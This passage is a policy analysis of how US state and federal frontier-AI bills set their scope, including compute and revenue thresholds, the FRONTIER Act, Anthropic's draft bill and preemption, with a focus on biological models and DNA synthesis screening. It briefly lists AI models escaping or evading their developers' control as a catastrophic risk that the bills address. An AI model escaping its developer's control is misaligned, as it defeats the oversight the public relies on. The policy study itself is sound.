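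Bommasani and colleagues, in their report for California, treat thresholds as practical compromises. A threshold has to separate the few developers a law covers from everyone else, and it helps if developers can tell early whether they are covered and outsiders can check. Compute meets these needs well but is a weaker measure of danger, so they reject reliance on any single metric. They point to the EU AI Act, which lets officials designate models that fall below its compute threshold, and they want lawmakers to be able to replace the metric as well as update the number. California followed this advice only partly. It combined compute with revenue, but neither measures what a model can do, and no official can designate a dangerous model that falls below the threshold.

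The most common objection to the compute threshold is that training is becoming more efficient. The Assembly committee conceded that as training improves, developers may need less compute to build a model capable of catastrophic harm. If the compute needed for the same abilities fell by two-thirds each year, a model that needs 3 × 10^26 operations today would need 10^26 next year and about 3 × 10^25 the year after, well below the threshold.

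Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that new abilities tend to appear first in the largest models, so the law applies when a danger is new and least understood. By the time smaller developers catch up, officials should know what to expect. Thresholds can therefore help with early warning, but they are less useful for prevention, because a smaller developer's model with the same abilities can be just as harmful two years later, and its developer would have no duty to test it.

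A fixed threshold covers more models as spending on compute grows. Crowell & Moring report that only a handful of models now exceed 10^26, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The same threshold can therefore miss efficient, dangerous models while covering large ones that no longer stand out. The Trump administration's executive order on voluntary model sharing sets no number and leaves the decision to the director of the National Security Agency. This is more flexible, but a company cannot tell for itself whether it qualifies, which would be a serious flaw in a law with penalties. Export controls provide a longer record of how numerical thresholds work as hardware improves.

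A newer problem is that training thresholds ignore the computation a model uses at run time, although a model can often give better answers if it works on a question for longer. The state laws deal with part of this by counting reinforcement learning, which developers use to teach models to reason at length, but they don't count the reasoning itself. It is hard to see how they could, since users help decide how long a model runs and the developer cannot know the total before release. Testing what a model can do when given plenty of time would be a better response than changing the compute threshold. Large developers could include such a test in their frameworks, although the laws don't require it.

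Newsom's objection about small specialised models remains. Defenders of the state laws can reply that no single law has to address every danger, and that biological models need a different trigger anyway. The evidence on chatbots partly supports this reply, because general-purpose models now seem worth covering whether or not biological ones are. But the reply holds only if someone writes a separate rule for biological models, and none of these three laws includes one.

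### Companies instead of models

Another approach is to regulate companies. A developer that passed some test of size or spending would have duties covering all its AI work, so officials would not have to decide which of its models counted. Many of the state laws' requirements already concern the whole company, such as protecting model weights, assessing the internal use of models and letting employees report dangers. A company-wide duty could also cover the company's own distilled models and those trained with just under 10^26 operations.

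A rule for every model made by a large AI company would cover AlphaFold 3, which SB 53 does not, but it would still miss Evo 2 and most other academic models. It might also require a company to write risk assessments for hundreds of harmless products. Adding a test for individual models could avoid this, but lawmakers would again face the difficulty of choosing that test.

Revenue has the same faults that Bommasani and colleagues found in measures of company size. The 2025 version of the RAISE Act used spending on compute, which is closer to the activity being regulated. It defined a large developer as one that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models. That test would have covered a well-funded start-up with no sales, but it would not have helped with biological models, which cost far less to train.

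### Uses and impact

Wang and colleagues would generally leave technical measures out of the law and regulate what people do with AI and what happens as a result. They give a climate model as one example of a harmless system that a compute threshold could catch. The state laws exclude climate models because they would fail the breadth test. Biological models fail the same test, so removing it would bring in both. A state that wanted to cover only the biological models would need to name them.

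A law that regulates uses of AI is weak against biological attacks. Using a biological weapon is already a grave crime, and another rule about chatbots will not deter someone willing to commit it. Nor can penalties afterwards undo an epidemic. Wang and colleagues accept this. They would allow technical triggers as a last resort if rules on use are impractical, if the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and if the rule's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. They give biosecurity as a possible case.

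The state laws do fairly well by these standards. Rules on use are impractical for the reason just given, and the harm would clearly be severe. It is more disputed whether the harm is plausible and attributable to general-purpose models, although newer evidence makes this easier to argue than it was when Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The burden and the benefits are both modest, because the laws mainly require leading developers to publish documents they had mostly written already. SB 1047 would have been harder to justify, because it could have kept a model off the market based on tests that were, and still are, difficult to interpret.

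California will soon have a chance to reconsider what triggers its law, unless Congress overrides the state laws first. The Department of Technology must send its first recommendations to the legislature by 1 January 2027, after consulting academics, companies and open-source developers, and it may propose criteria based on what models can do. It must review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not the definition of "foundation model", which contains the breadth test. The department could still propose a definition of "frontier model" that doesn't depend on the term "foundation model", but its instructions don't require it to consider biological models.

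## The federal bills of 2026: broad scope, listed risks

The most developed attempt to replace the state laws with a federal one began in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft. The draft put binding duties on companies that had trained a frontier model and had more than $500 million in annual revenue (Hendrix 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). It would also have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but judged that as written it would do more harm than good because it displaced so much state law.

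The sponsors then split up the draft. Most of it became eleven bills, which the House Science Committee approved in July (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The safety provisions became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

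### Three tiers of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model almost exactly as California's SB 53 does, with the same breadth test and threshold of 10^26 operations. Its definition therefore also excludes Evo 2 and other biological models.

The bill sorts developers into three tiers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. The thresholds below come from the bill and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. Developers in each tier also have the duties listed for the tiers above it in the table.

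| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report with each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly compliance audit; register with the Commerce Department; report regularly on risks from internal use |
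| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed evaluator, who reports at least every six months on whether the company's safeguards are adequate |

The revenue test for a large developer works out to about $17 million a year, roughly one-thirtieth of California's figure. But a company must meet both tests, so a start-up with no sales would stay in the lowest tier even if it had spent billions on training.

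The lowest tier leaves a significant gap for biological risk. Developers reporting on a new model must include any catastrophic-risk assessments they made under their safety framework, but only large developers need a framework. A smaller developer could release a frontier model and truthfully report that it had made no such assessment. It would still be more exposed to penalties than under California's law, because the bill's penalties of up to $1 million a day apply to every tier.

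The state laws let each company decide how dangerous a model must be before the company acts. The bill addresses this weakness for the largest companies. Its yearly audit, much like the one in Illinois, only checks whether a company has followed its own framework, but a licensed evaluator must judge whether the framework is good enough. The evaluator can delegate the biological part to specialists. The Commerce Department could convene expert panels on particular risks to advise it on which evaluators to license.

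The evaluator judges whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. If an evaluator thinks a model has a one in 10,000 chance each year of contributing to an attack that kills a million people, the expected toll is 100 deaths a year. The developer could argue that the model saves more lives than that by speeding up drug research. Many people would reject that trade, since an epidemic is irreversible and drug research can usually wait. The bill does not specify whether to give catastrophes extra weight.

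Officials could raise the bill's thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but not lower them. When reviewing the thresholds, they would have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are mostly a reason to lower the compute threshold. If a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations turned out to give novices real help with a weapon, only Congress could bring it under the law. Biden's executive order let the Secretary of Commerce raise or lower its thresholds.

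### Which risks count

The bill's definition of catastrophic risk closely follows the one in California's SB 53. It sets the same threshold of harm (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage) and lists the same three routes to that harm: help with weapons, attacks or crimes without human oversight, and escape from control. It adds cyber weapons to SB 53's list of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

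The FRONTIER Act's weapons clause refers to "assistance that is not publicly available", while California's SB 53 refers to "expert-level assistance", a difference that matters for biology. The federal wording suits the danger of a chatbot coaching a novice, because nobody has to decide whether patient, basic advice counts as expert-level. But it may leave a loophole. Once a free, downloadable model gives a certain kind of help, a developer could argue that the same help from its own model is publicly available. Elsewhere, the bill excludes information that people can already get from a source other than a foundation model, so a fact available only from another chatbot is not excluded. The weapons clause has no such qualification. A court might well read the two provisions together and reject the developer's argument, but the argument will become more tempting as open models improve.

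The bill also excludes lawful activity by the federal government and keeps California's exclusion for models combined with other software. The largest exclusion is in the definition of "catastrophic risk", which covers only risks from frontier models. The risk that someone could use only Evo 2 to design a pathogen that kills thousands of people would not qualify.

### Broad in models, narrow in harms

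The FRONTIER Act sets one group of conditions for who must test and report, and a stricter group for when the government may intervene. Other laws could reconcile broad and narrow rules in the same way. A law can require every developer of a powerful model to look for dangers, whatever the model is for, because testing and reporting are fairly cheap. It can let officials stop a model only over a short list of severe harms, so that they cannot use this power against a chatbot whose legal advice or politics they dislike.

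Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order could last up to 45 days in most cases, and could take effect before the developer had a hearing if the danger was too urgent to wait. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making new findings. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully defied an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

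These orders would cover some smaller models that the rest of the bill leaves out. They would normally extend to fine-tuned versions of the suspended model and to later models trained largely on its outputs. In principle, that could include a specialised biological model trained on sequences that a frontier model generated. But an order would bind only the original developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly acted together with them. It would probably not bind a laboratory that had independently downloaded the model and retrained it on virus genomes.

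A draft bill from Anthropic is the clearest example of the middle design. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, citing Politico, reports that company representatives had been showing it to members of Congress by mid-October. The bill would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control. The reported list omits chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, which the FRONTIER Act includes.

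Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C., before suspending a model, and no other federal agency could suspend one. Anthropic has a direct interest in such limits, since the government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

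How well either bill would work for biology depends heavily on how it defines "imminent". A cyberattack can follow within minutes of a model's help, whereas someone making a biological agent needs weeks or months in a laboratory, mostly out of the developer's sight. If the government could act only when an attack was close, it would rarely be able to act in time. The FRONTIER Act mostly avoids this problem by defining an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, which requires the risk to exist now even if the attack is still far off. The published accounts of Anthropic's draft do not include its definition, and a narrow one could make the biological trigger almost useless.

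The draft builds on Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), which would have regulators consider a model as deployed, with its filters working. Anthropic has already judged that its models could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. That sounds like grounds for intervention, but under this approach a capable model with good filters could stay on sale. A model with published weights would be much harder to defend, because users can remove its safeguards.

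The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) attributes the financial thresholds to the framework, so the draft bill may use different ones. The compute threshold is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's, and the framework does not require models to be general. A successor to Evo 2 would need about 4.4 times as much compute to exceed the compute threshold, but the financial thresholds would exempt most laboratories that build such models.

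The framework's reporting duty could also cover biological models at the largest companies. At least every six months, a covered developer would have to publish a risk report that discusses biological weapons, among other risks, and covers all the models it offers to outside users. Read literally, this would require Google to consider AlphaFold 3 along with its chatbots, which none of the state laws requires.

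For everyone else who builds or uses biological tools, the framework relies on other defences. It recommends mandatory DNA synthesis screening, better disease surveillance, and stockpiles of protective equipment, because these work wherever the dangerous capability comes from. This approach is sensible if screening works well, but it still leaves a small developer free to publish a hazardous biological model without testing it.

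### Two proposals in the Senate

Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed a less definite scope in October. Her framework, described in the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for "AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm". The listed dangers include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Developers could not release covered models until an independent audit confirmed that the models met the standards.

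Cantwell's framework has no compute threshold and does not require a model to be general-purpose. It also calls for specialised standards for open-source models, and most of the leading biological models are free to download. A bill based on it could therefore cover a dangerous protein model. But the framework is about "frontier AI", which may be meant to include only large general-purpose systems. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) notes that the framework contains no legislative text. One aide suggested that testing whether a model can design a biological weapon might need national security expertise, but did not say which models the government would test.

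Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It sets a much firmer boundary, creating an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy for AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, it does not require the system to be general, so it would cover a biological model whose training exceeded that threshold. Of these two proposals, only Cantwell's could cover today's biological models, and only if the eventual bill defined its scope by danger instead of size.

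### Could a state still regulate biological models?

Neither the state laws nor the FRONTIER Act covers biological models, so a state might want to write its own rule for them. If Congress passes the FRONTIER Act, the bill's preemption clause would determine whether a state could do so.

Section 9 would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and evaluations, or incident reporting. This appears to block a state rule on biological models. The clause defines a developer as anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, which includes a university group with a protein model. It also refers throughout to "an AI model", although the bill's own duties apply only to frontier models.

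The parts on disclosure and audits, however, apply only to "catastrophic risks", which the bill defines as coming from frontier models. If California required the developers of Evo 2 to publish the results of biological safety tests, the tests would concern a grave danger but not a catastrophic risk as the bill defines it, so the bill would probably not preempt the rule. A developer could reply that Congress must have written "AI model" for a reason, and that the sponsors wanted to prevent a patchwork of state rules. The argument from the definition seems stronger, but the question would remain uncertain until a court ruled on it.

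States' power to require incident reports is more doubtful. That part of the clause covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", including the theft of model weights, and does not depend on the defined term. A state might therefore be unable to require the developer of a protein model to report a theft, even though no federal law would require a report either. The state could argue that the heading, which refers to "frontier AI", narrows the clause, but the clause's wording does not support that reading.

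A state rule requiring developers to keep certain virus data out of training would have a better chance, because it does not concern disclosure, audits or incident reports and so the clause does not seem to cover it. Oddly, a state would then have more freedom to restrict how developers train a biological model than to require a report when somebody steals one. Even so, courts can set aside a state law that conflicts with a federal law's purpose, whether or not a clause mentions it.

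The parent draft would have left states much less room to regulate. It would have displaced state laws on how developers build models, apparently including models for which it created no federal duties. For three years, a state could not have required a protein-model developer to leave out hazardous data. The FRONTIER Act's clause covers fewer subjects but has no expiry date.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan was preparing a rewrite in November that would instead displace only state laws less stringent than the federal one. Federal law would then set a minimum, and states could go further. A state rule on biological models should survive, because the federal law would impose no duties on their developers, so any state duty would be stricter.

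The table compares how each version would likely affect four possible state rules. The last column assumes the reported wording means what it appears to mean.

| State rule | June discussion draft | FRONTIER Act, July text | Reported November rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological-model developers must publish safety tests before release | Probably blocked | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
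| They must report stolen model weights | Unclear | Probably blocked | Probably allowed |
| They must leave certain virus data out of training | Blocked | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
| DNA sellers must screen orders | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

States could regulate DNA sellers under every version, because such rules do not target AI developers. The July text would also let states regulate people who use biological models, as long as the rules do not create duties for developers over training or release.

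A state rule that included general-purpose models would be more vulnerable. If it applied to every model trained on a given amount of biological data, a large chatbot might fall under both the state and federal laws, and the federal law would displace the state's disclosure duties for that chatbot. A careful state legislature would exclude frontier models. Under the November version that exclusion might be unnecessary, but the meaning of "less stringent" could cause disputes. A state law might cover more of a company's models than the federal law but require less for each one, and it is unclear how a court would compare the two.

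The July text is also ambiguous about what counts as a "new" obligation. If "new" means adopted after the federal law, the California, New York and Illinois laws would stay in force because they predate the bill, even though the summary from Trahan's office lists them as targets. The sponsors presumably meant any obligation beyond the federal ones, and it would help to write that into the bill.

Anthropic's draft would displace state rules in much the same three areas, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. The company's earlier framework recommends resolving any ambiguity in favour of the states. If the bill included that recommendation, it would settle most of these questions for biological models. OpenAI has instead called for a "reverse federalism" in which federal law adopts what states have already passed, as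 Khan (2026) describes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Since those state laws leave out biological models, a federal law that copied them would too.

### Where things stood in December 2026

None of these proposals had become law by early December. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no consensus on which ideas would make it into final legislation, and lawmakers had not agreed whether to preempt state laws.

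Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reported 11 co-sponsors by mid-November, but Obernolte had not endorsed Trahan's rewrite, and she was considering going ahead without him. In the Senate, Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, was preparing a bill with the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune. Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) cited sources who said this bill was the only option with a chance of passing before 2027.

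Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. They will choose which bills move forward, and Cantwell may chair the Commerce Committee again. But they will not have the 60 votes that most Senate bills need, and they will be well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. President Trump has resisted anything that might slow the AI industry. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and is one of the new House Democrats, now wants federal safety standards with independent checks.

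Until Congress acts, federal policy on frontier models rests mainly on two voluntary arrangements. The first is an executive order on voluntary model sharing from the start of June, whose title Khan gives as "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* describes it as a sign that the administration was turning towards oversight, at least on national security. The second is an accord that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed with Trump in September. It relies largely on internal and external auditors to assess safety. Neither arrangement obliges anyone to test a biological model, and a company that withdrew from the accord would face no legal penalty.

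## DNA synthesis and federal money: from funding condition to proposed statute

While Congress debated frontier models, the White House issued a rule on biological risk that does not regulate AI models. The 2026 National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, dated 5 November, restricts where federally funded scientists may buy custom DNA and RNA (nucleic acids). It applies when a digital design becomes physical material, so it works the same way whether the design came from a chatbot, a protein model or a published paper.

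### What a supplier checks

A scientist who needs a piece of DNA usually sends the sequence to a company as text and receives the molecule by post. Companies that screen orders compare each sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If part of an order matches a worrying sequence, called a sequence of concern, staff look into the customer, the institution and the planned use before deciding whether to fill the order. They may also report it to the FBI. These companies also check customers' identities and keep records, so investigators can trace the material to its buyer if a dangerous order gets through.

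Suppliers began screening DNA orders voluntarily. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes two events that increased the pressure on them. In 2002 scientists showed that they could make infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA. In 2006 a Guardian journalist used an invented company name to buy a short piece of the smallpox genome, after taking scientific advice on how to keep the risk low. Five suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common protocol. The US government published voluntary guidance a year later.

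The 2010 version of the guidance focused on organisms and toxins that the government already controlled. A 2023 revision added any sequence that contributes to disease or toxicity, even if it comes from an unlisted organism. The wider definition should catch more, but the government acknowledged that a full database of such sequences might not exist. It is also more expensive to apply, because experts may have to judge what an unfamiliar sequence does, while software can compare an order with a list. The price of DNA has fallen steadily, so the experts' time makes up a growing share of an order's cost.

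A supplier that skips the checks can therefore undercut one that does them. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack writes from the point of view of a company that screens. He says responsible suppliers accept delays and sometimes turn down business, and that a competitor may then win the order. Part of the industry has asked for regulation for this reason.

### From guidance to a condition of funding

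Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which set the compute threshold for biological models, also began to turn the screening guidance into a requirement. It led the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to issue the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024). Anyone receiving federal money for life-science research would be able to buy synthetic nucleic acids, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from suppliers that followed the framework.

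*A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes the two planned stages of screening. From 26 April 2025, suppliers were to check sequences of 200 nucleotides (the building blocks of DNA and RNA) or longer against existing government lists. From 13 October 2026, they were to screen sequences as short as 50 nucleotides, look for dangerous sequences from unlisted organisms, and detect short orders that could be combined into something of concern.

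The framework relied on suppliers to attest to their own compliance. Biden's order had asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for technical specifications and the Department of Homeland Security for a way to stress-test screening. According to Epstein and colleagues, neither agency had delivered when Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

On 5 May 2025, nine days after the first stage was due to begin, Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on the safety and security of biological research. It gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework, with stronger enforcement, and called for legislative proposals within 180 days. ARI (2025), an advocacy group, welcomed the call for legislation as a recognition that only Congress could properly extend screening to research without federal funding. The administration's non-binding AI Action Plan, published that July, called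 for all institutions with federal research funding to use suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. It recommended enforcing this instead of relying on voluntary attestation, and proposed that suppliers share information about suspicious customers.

The 90 days ran out in August 2025 with no replacement. ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, said only that agencies would revise or replace the framework, in a notice on its page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Close observers disagreed about what was still in force. Epstein and colleagues treated the funding requirements as revoked. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, expected the second stage to begin on 13 October as planned, although the guidance suppliers needed had not appeared. The new policy arrived three weeks after that date.

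### The policy of November 2026

The new policy keeps the funding condition but no longer relies on suppliers to attest to their own compliance. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients of federal life-science funding must buy only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". To qualify, a supplier must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with NIST-verified software. It must also verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

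NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern, and test suppliers and their software by posing as a dangerous customer. Benchtop DNA synthesisers must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST checks. The government is phasing in the requirements, which take full effect in October 2027.

An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and become ineligible for federal money for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, which gives universities a strong reason to control purchasing centrally.

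Biosecurity specialists have mostly welcomed the policy, with reservations. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*, quotes Drew Endy of Stanford University calling the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. But Endy doubts that NIST will get enough money for the large workload it must handle quickly. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects a lot of new work for institutions' biosafety officers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the policy covers only new benchtop machines. It encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back or exchange the many already in laboratories.

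### Why the government can do this without a new statute

The policy works through funding agreements. Congress has already authorised federal agencies to award grants and set their terms, and a university that dislikes the terms can decline the money. American courts require such conditions to be clear and related to the purpose of the funding, which is easy to show for a rule about how biologists buy DNA. A duty on a private company that takes no federal money would need a statute to authorise it. ARI thought that existing laws on controlled pathogens might give the government some authority over DNA suppliers, but wanted Congress to make that authority clearer.

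The agreement also provides a penalty, because the policy ties compliance to federal payments under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. A university that knowingly claimed money while breaking the condition could be liable for several times the government's loss.

A funding condition can also extend to research that the government does not fund. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* describes a July 2026 policy that ends federal funding for certain experiments that could make a biological agent more dangerous. The policy also directs institutions to monitor some research that other funders pay for. A university with a few federal grants may therefore have to change how it runs all its laboratories, while a biotechnology company with none is unaffected.

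### Whom the condition misses

Private companies, privately funded laboratories and individuals can still buy from any supplier. *A risk-based framework* cites an estimate that 25 per cent of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) cites a similar split for all American life-science research, and estimates that the United States accounts for 30 to 40 per cent of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA. If purchases were divided as research is, the condition would directly cover 23 to 30 per cent of the world market. The real share is probably lower, because drug companies are among the largest buyers.

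The share of orders is also a poor guide to the share of risk. Someone planning an attack does not need a federal grant and can choose a supplier outside the scheme, so the condition stops such a person mainly by changing how suppliers treat customers without federal funding. A supplier with both federally funded and private customers may find it simplest to screen everyone, and Esvelt hopes that many will. But the policy does not require this, and a supplier with no federally funded customers has little reason to pay for screening. As NTI points out, the policy's preamble acknowledges that responsible firms have had to compete with those that skip safeguards.

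Some evidence suggests that such incentives work. A 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute, which Epstein and colleagues discuss, found that compliance with the voluntary guidance was already widespread. It argued that a funding condition would be a strong incentive because so many customers for longer DNA were federal grantees or contractors. Mehta and Hopkins report that by 2024 the major suppliers commonly screened their orders, while smaller ones were inconsistent. The firms most likely to respond to federal money may therefore be the ones that already screen.

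### Could federal purchasing do the same for AI models?

The government also buys AI, and could refuse to buy from any developer that had not tested its models for biological risk. The White House Office of Management and Budget already sets terms for these purchases, but they don't address biological risk.

The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-22, from April 2025, tells agencies to protect government data, avoid dependence on a single vendor and favour American products. Vendors may not use non-public government data to train commercial models without consent. A companion memorandum on agencies' use of AI, M-25-21, requires testing and impact assessments for "high-impact" uses, which are presumed to include work with hazardous chemicals and biological agents. These requirements protect people if an agency's own system fails in a dangerous setting, but they do not require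 anyone to assess whether the same model could help a member of the public make a weapon.

In December 2025 the budget office added memorandum M-26-04, which gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies for large language models. The models must be truthful and ideologically neutral, and vendors must supply documents such as an acceptable-use policy and a model card (a summary of how a model was built and tested). A model card may well describe biological tests, but the memorandum does not require this. The government therefore uses contracts to influence how models behave, but has so far not used these memoranda to reduce the risk of biological misuse.

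A biological condition on federal money would do the most good if it also changed the models used outside government. The Internet of Things Cybersecurity Improvement Act of 2020 is a useful precedent. It required NIST to write minimum security guidelines for federal agencies' connected devices, such as cameras and sensors. From December 2022, it barred agencies without a waiver from buying devices that would prevent them from following the guidelines. Supporters hoped that manufacturers would build all their devices to the federal standard rather than make separate versions for the government.

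There is little evidence that this happened. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in December 2024 that some agencies had not finished listing the connected devices they owned, or did not expect to finish on time. Without a complete list, an agency can't enforce a purchasing standard well. No published study appears to separate the law's effect on consumer devices from other pressures on manufacturers. Governments also took more direct steps to make consumer devices safer. The US Federal Communications Commission approved a voluntary security label in 2024, drawing on NIST's criteria, and a British law against universal default passwords took effect the same year. The American purchasing law may have helped spread a common standard, but it doesn't seem to have transformed the market.

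Spillover may be weaker still for AI. A camera manufacturer saves money by making one version, whereas a developer can easily change a model's safeguards for different customers. Anthropic already sells the same model in two forms with different limits on biology. A purchasing rule would therefore have to cover everything a developer offers to the public, as a condition of selling anything to the government. A developer with little federal business might give up that business rather than comply.

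Federal purchasing conditions would do even less about biological models. Most of the leading ones are free to download, so there is no contract to attach a condition to. Research grants would work better, because many of these models come from academic groups, and the agencies that fund them could require a risk assessment before they train or release a model. Like the DNA condition, this requirement would not cover private developers or most foreign ones.

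### The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act

The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), or S. 3741, would extend DNA screening to the private market and give the Secretary of Commerce a year to write binding regulations. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the bill in January 2026.

The regulations would cover anyone who makes and sells synthetic nucleic acids to people in the United States, or who sells the equipment to make them. A foreign supplier with American customers would have to comply, and the source of a customer's money would no longer matter. Suppliers would have to screen orders for sequences of concern and verify that customers were who they claimed to be and had a legitimate purpose. They would also need a way to share information, with privacy protections, so that a central system could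 spot a dangerous order split among several companies, which a single supplier cannot easily do.

The definition names resellers of equipment but not resellers of DNA, and it would not cover an American supplier whose customers were all abroad. NTI wants the final law to include both DNA resellers and such exporters. A laboratory that makes DNA for its own use would also have no duty to screen, although the seller of its machine would.

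The bill's exemptions are narrow. Commerce could excuse suppliers from checking customers who order clearly harmless products, and let suppliers offer faster review to universities and other institutions with a good record. The bill has no matching exemption from sequence screening, no exemption for small suppliers and no minimum order length. Commerce would fill in much of the detail through the list of sequences of concern, which it would have to review, along with the rest of the regulations, at least every two years. Congress would thus decide who must comply, while officials, who can make changes faster, would decide which sequences are of concern.

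Auditors would check suppliers and send them test orders at random intervals. A supplier that failed could lose its certification after a grace period. The Attorney General could sue an individual for up to $500,000 or a company for up to $750,000. For a large supplier, losing certification might cost more than these penalties, because the bill would also bar "any person who receives Federal funds" from buying from a supplier that did not comply. Read literally, that phrase includes an aerospace contractor and perhaps a retired civil servant, so the regulations would probably have to narrow it. The bill allows lawsuits only for breaches of the screening duties, so it does not itself penalize a buyer who ignores this restriction.

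The bill would replace earlier federal screening guidelines only if they were voluntary. The November 2026 policy is compulsory for anyone who accepts federal money, so it would probably remain in force, and suppliers might have to satisfy two certification schemes. Congress wrote the bill before the policy existed, and could avoid this duplication by telling Commerce to use NIST's scheme for both.

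The bill would also give the director of OSTP 90 days to list every federal power over biosecurity and biosafety, judge whether agencies use those powers well, and identify overlaps and gaps. The director would then have another 90 days to report to Congress, including on whether new powers or a new agency were needed. The director could conclude that nobody has authority over dangerous biological models, but would not have to consider the question. The bill never mentions artificial intelligence by name. Its one clear reference to the technology is to a defensive use, NIST research on models that predict what a sequence does, which would help keep the list of concerns up to date.

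### Support for the bill, and its prospects

An open letter of 3 June 2026, which brought the subject wider attention, asked Congress to make screening and record-keeping mandatory that session, for DNA synthesis equipment as well as orders. The biotechnology magazine GEN reprinted it as *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), which names the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation as the main organisers. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the protein designer David Baker, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*.

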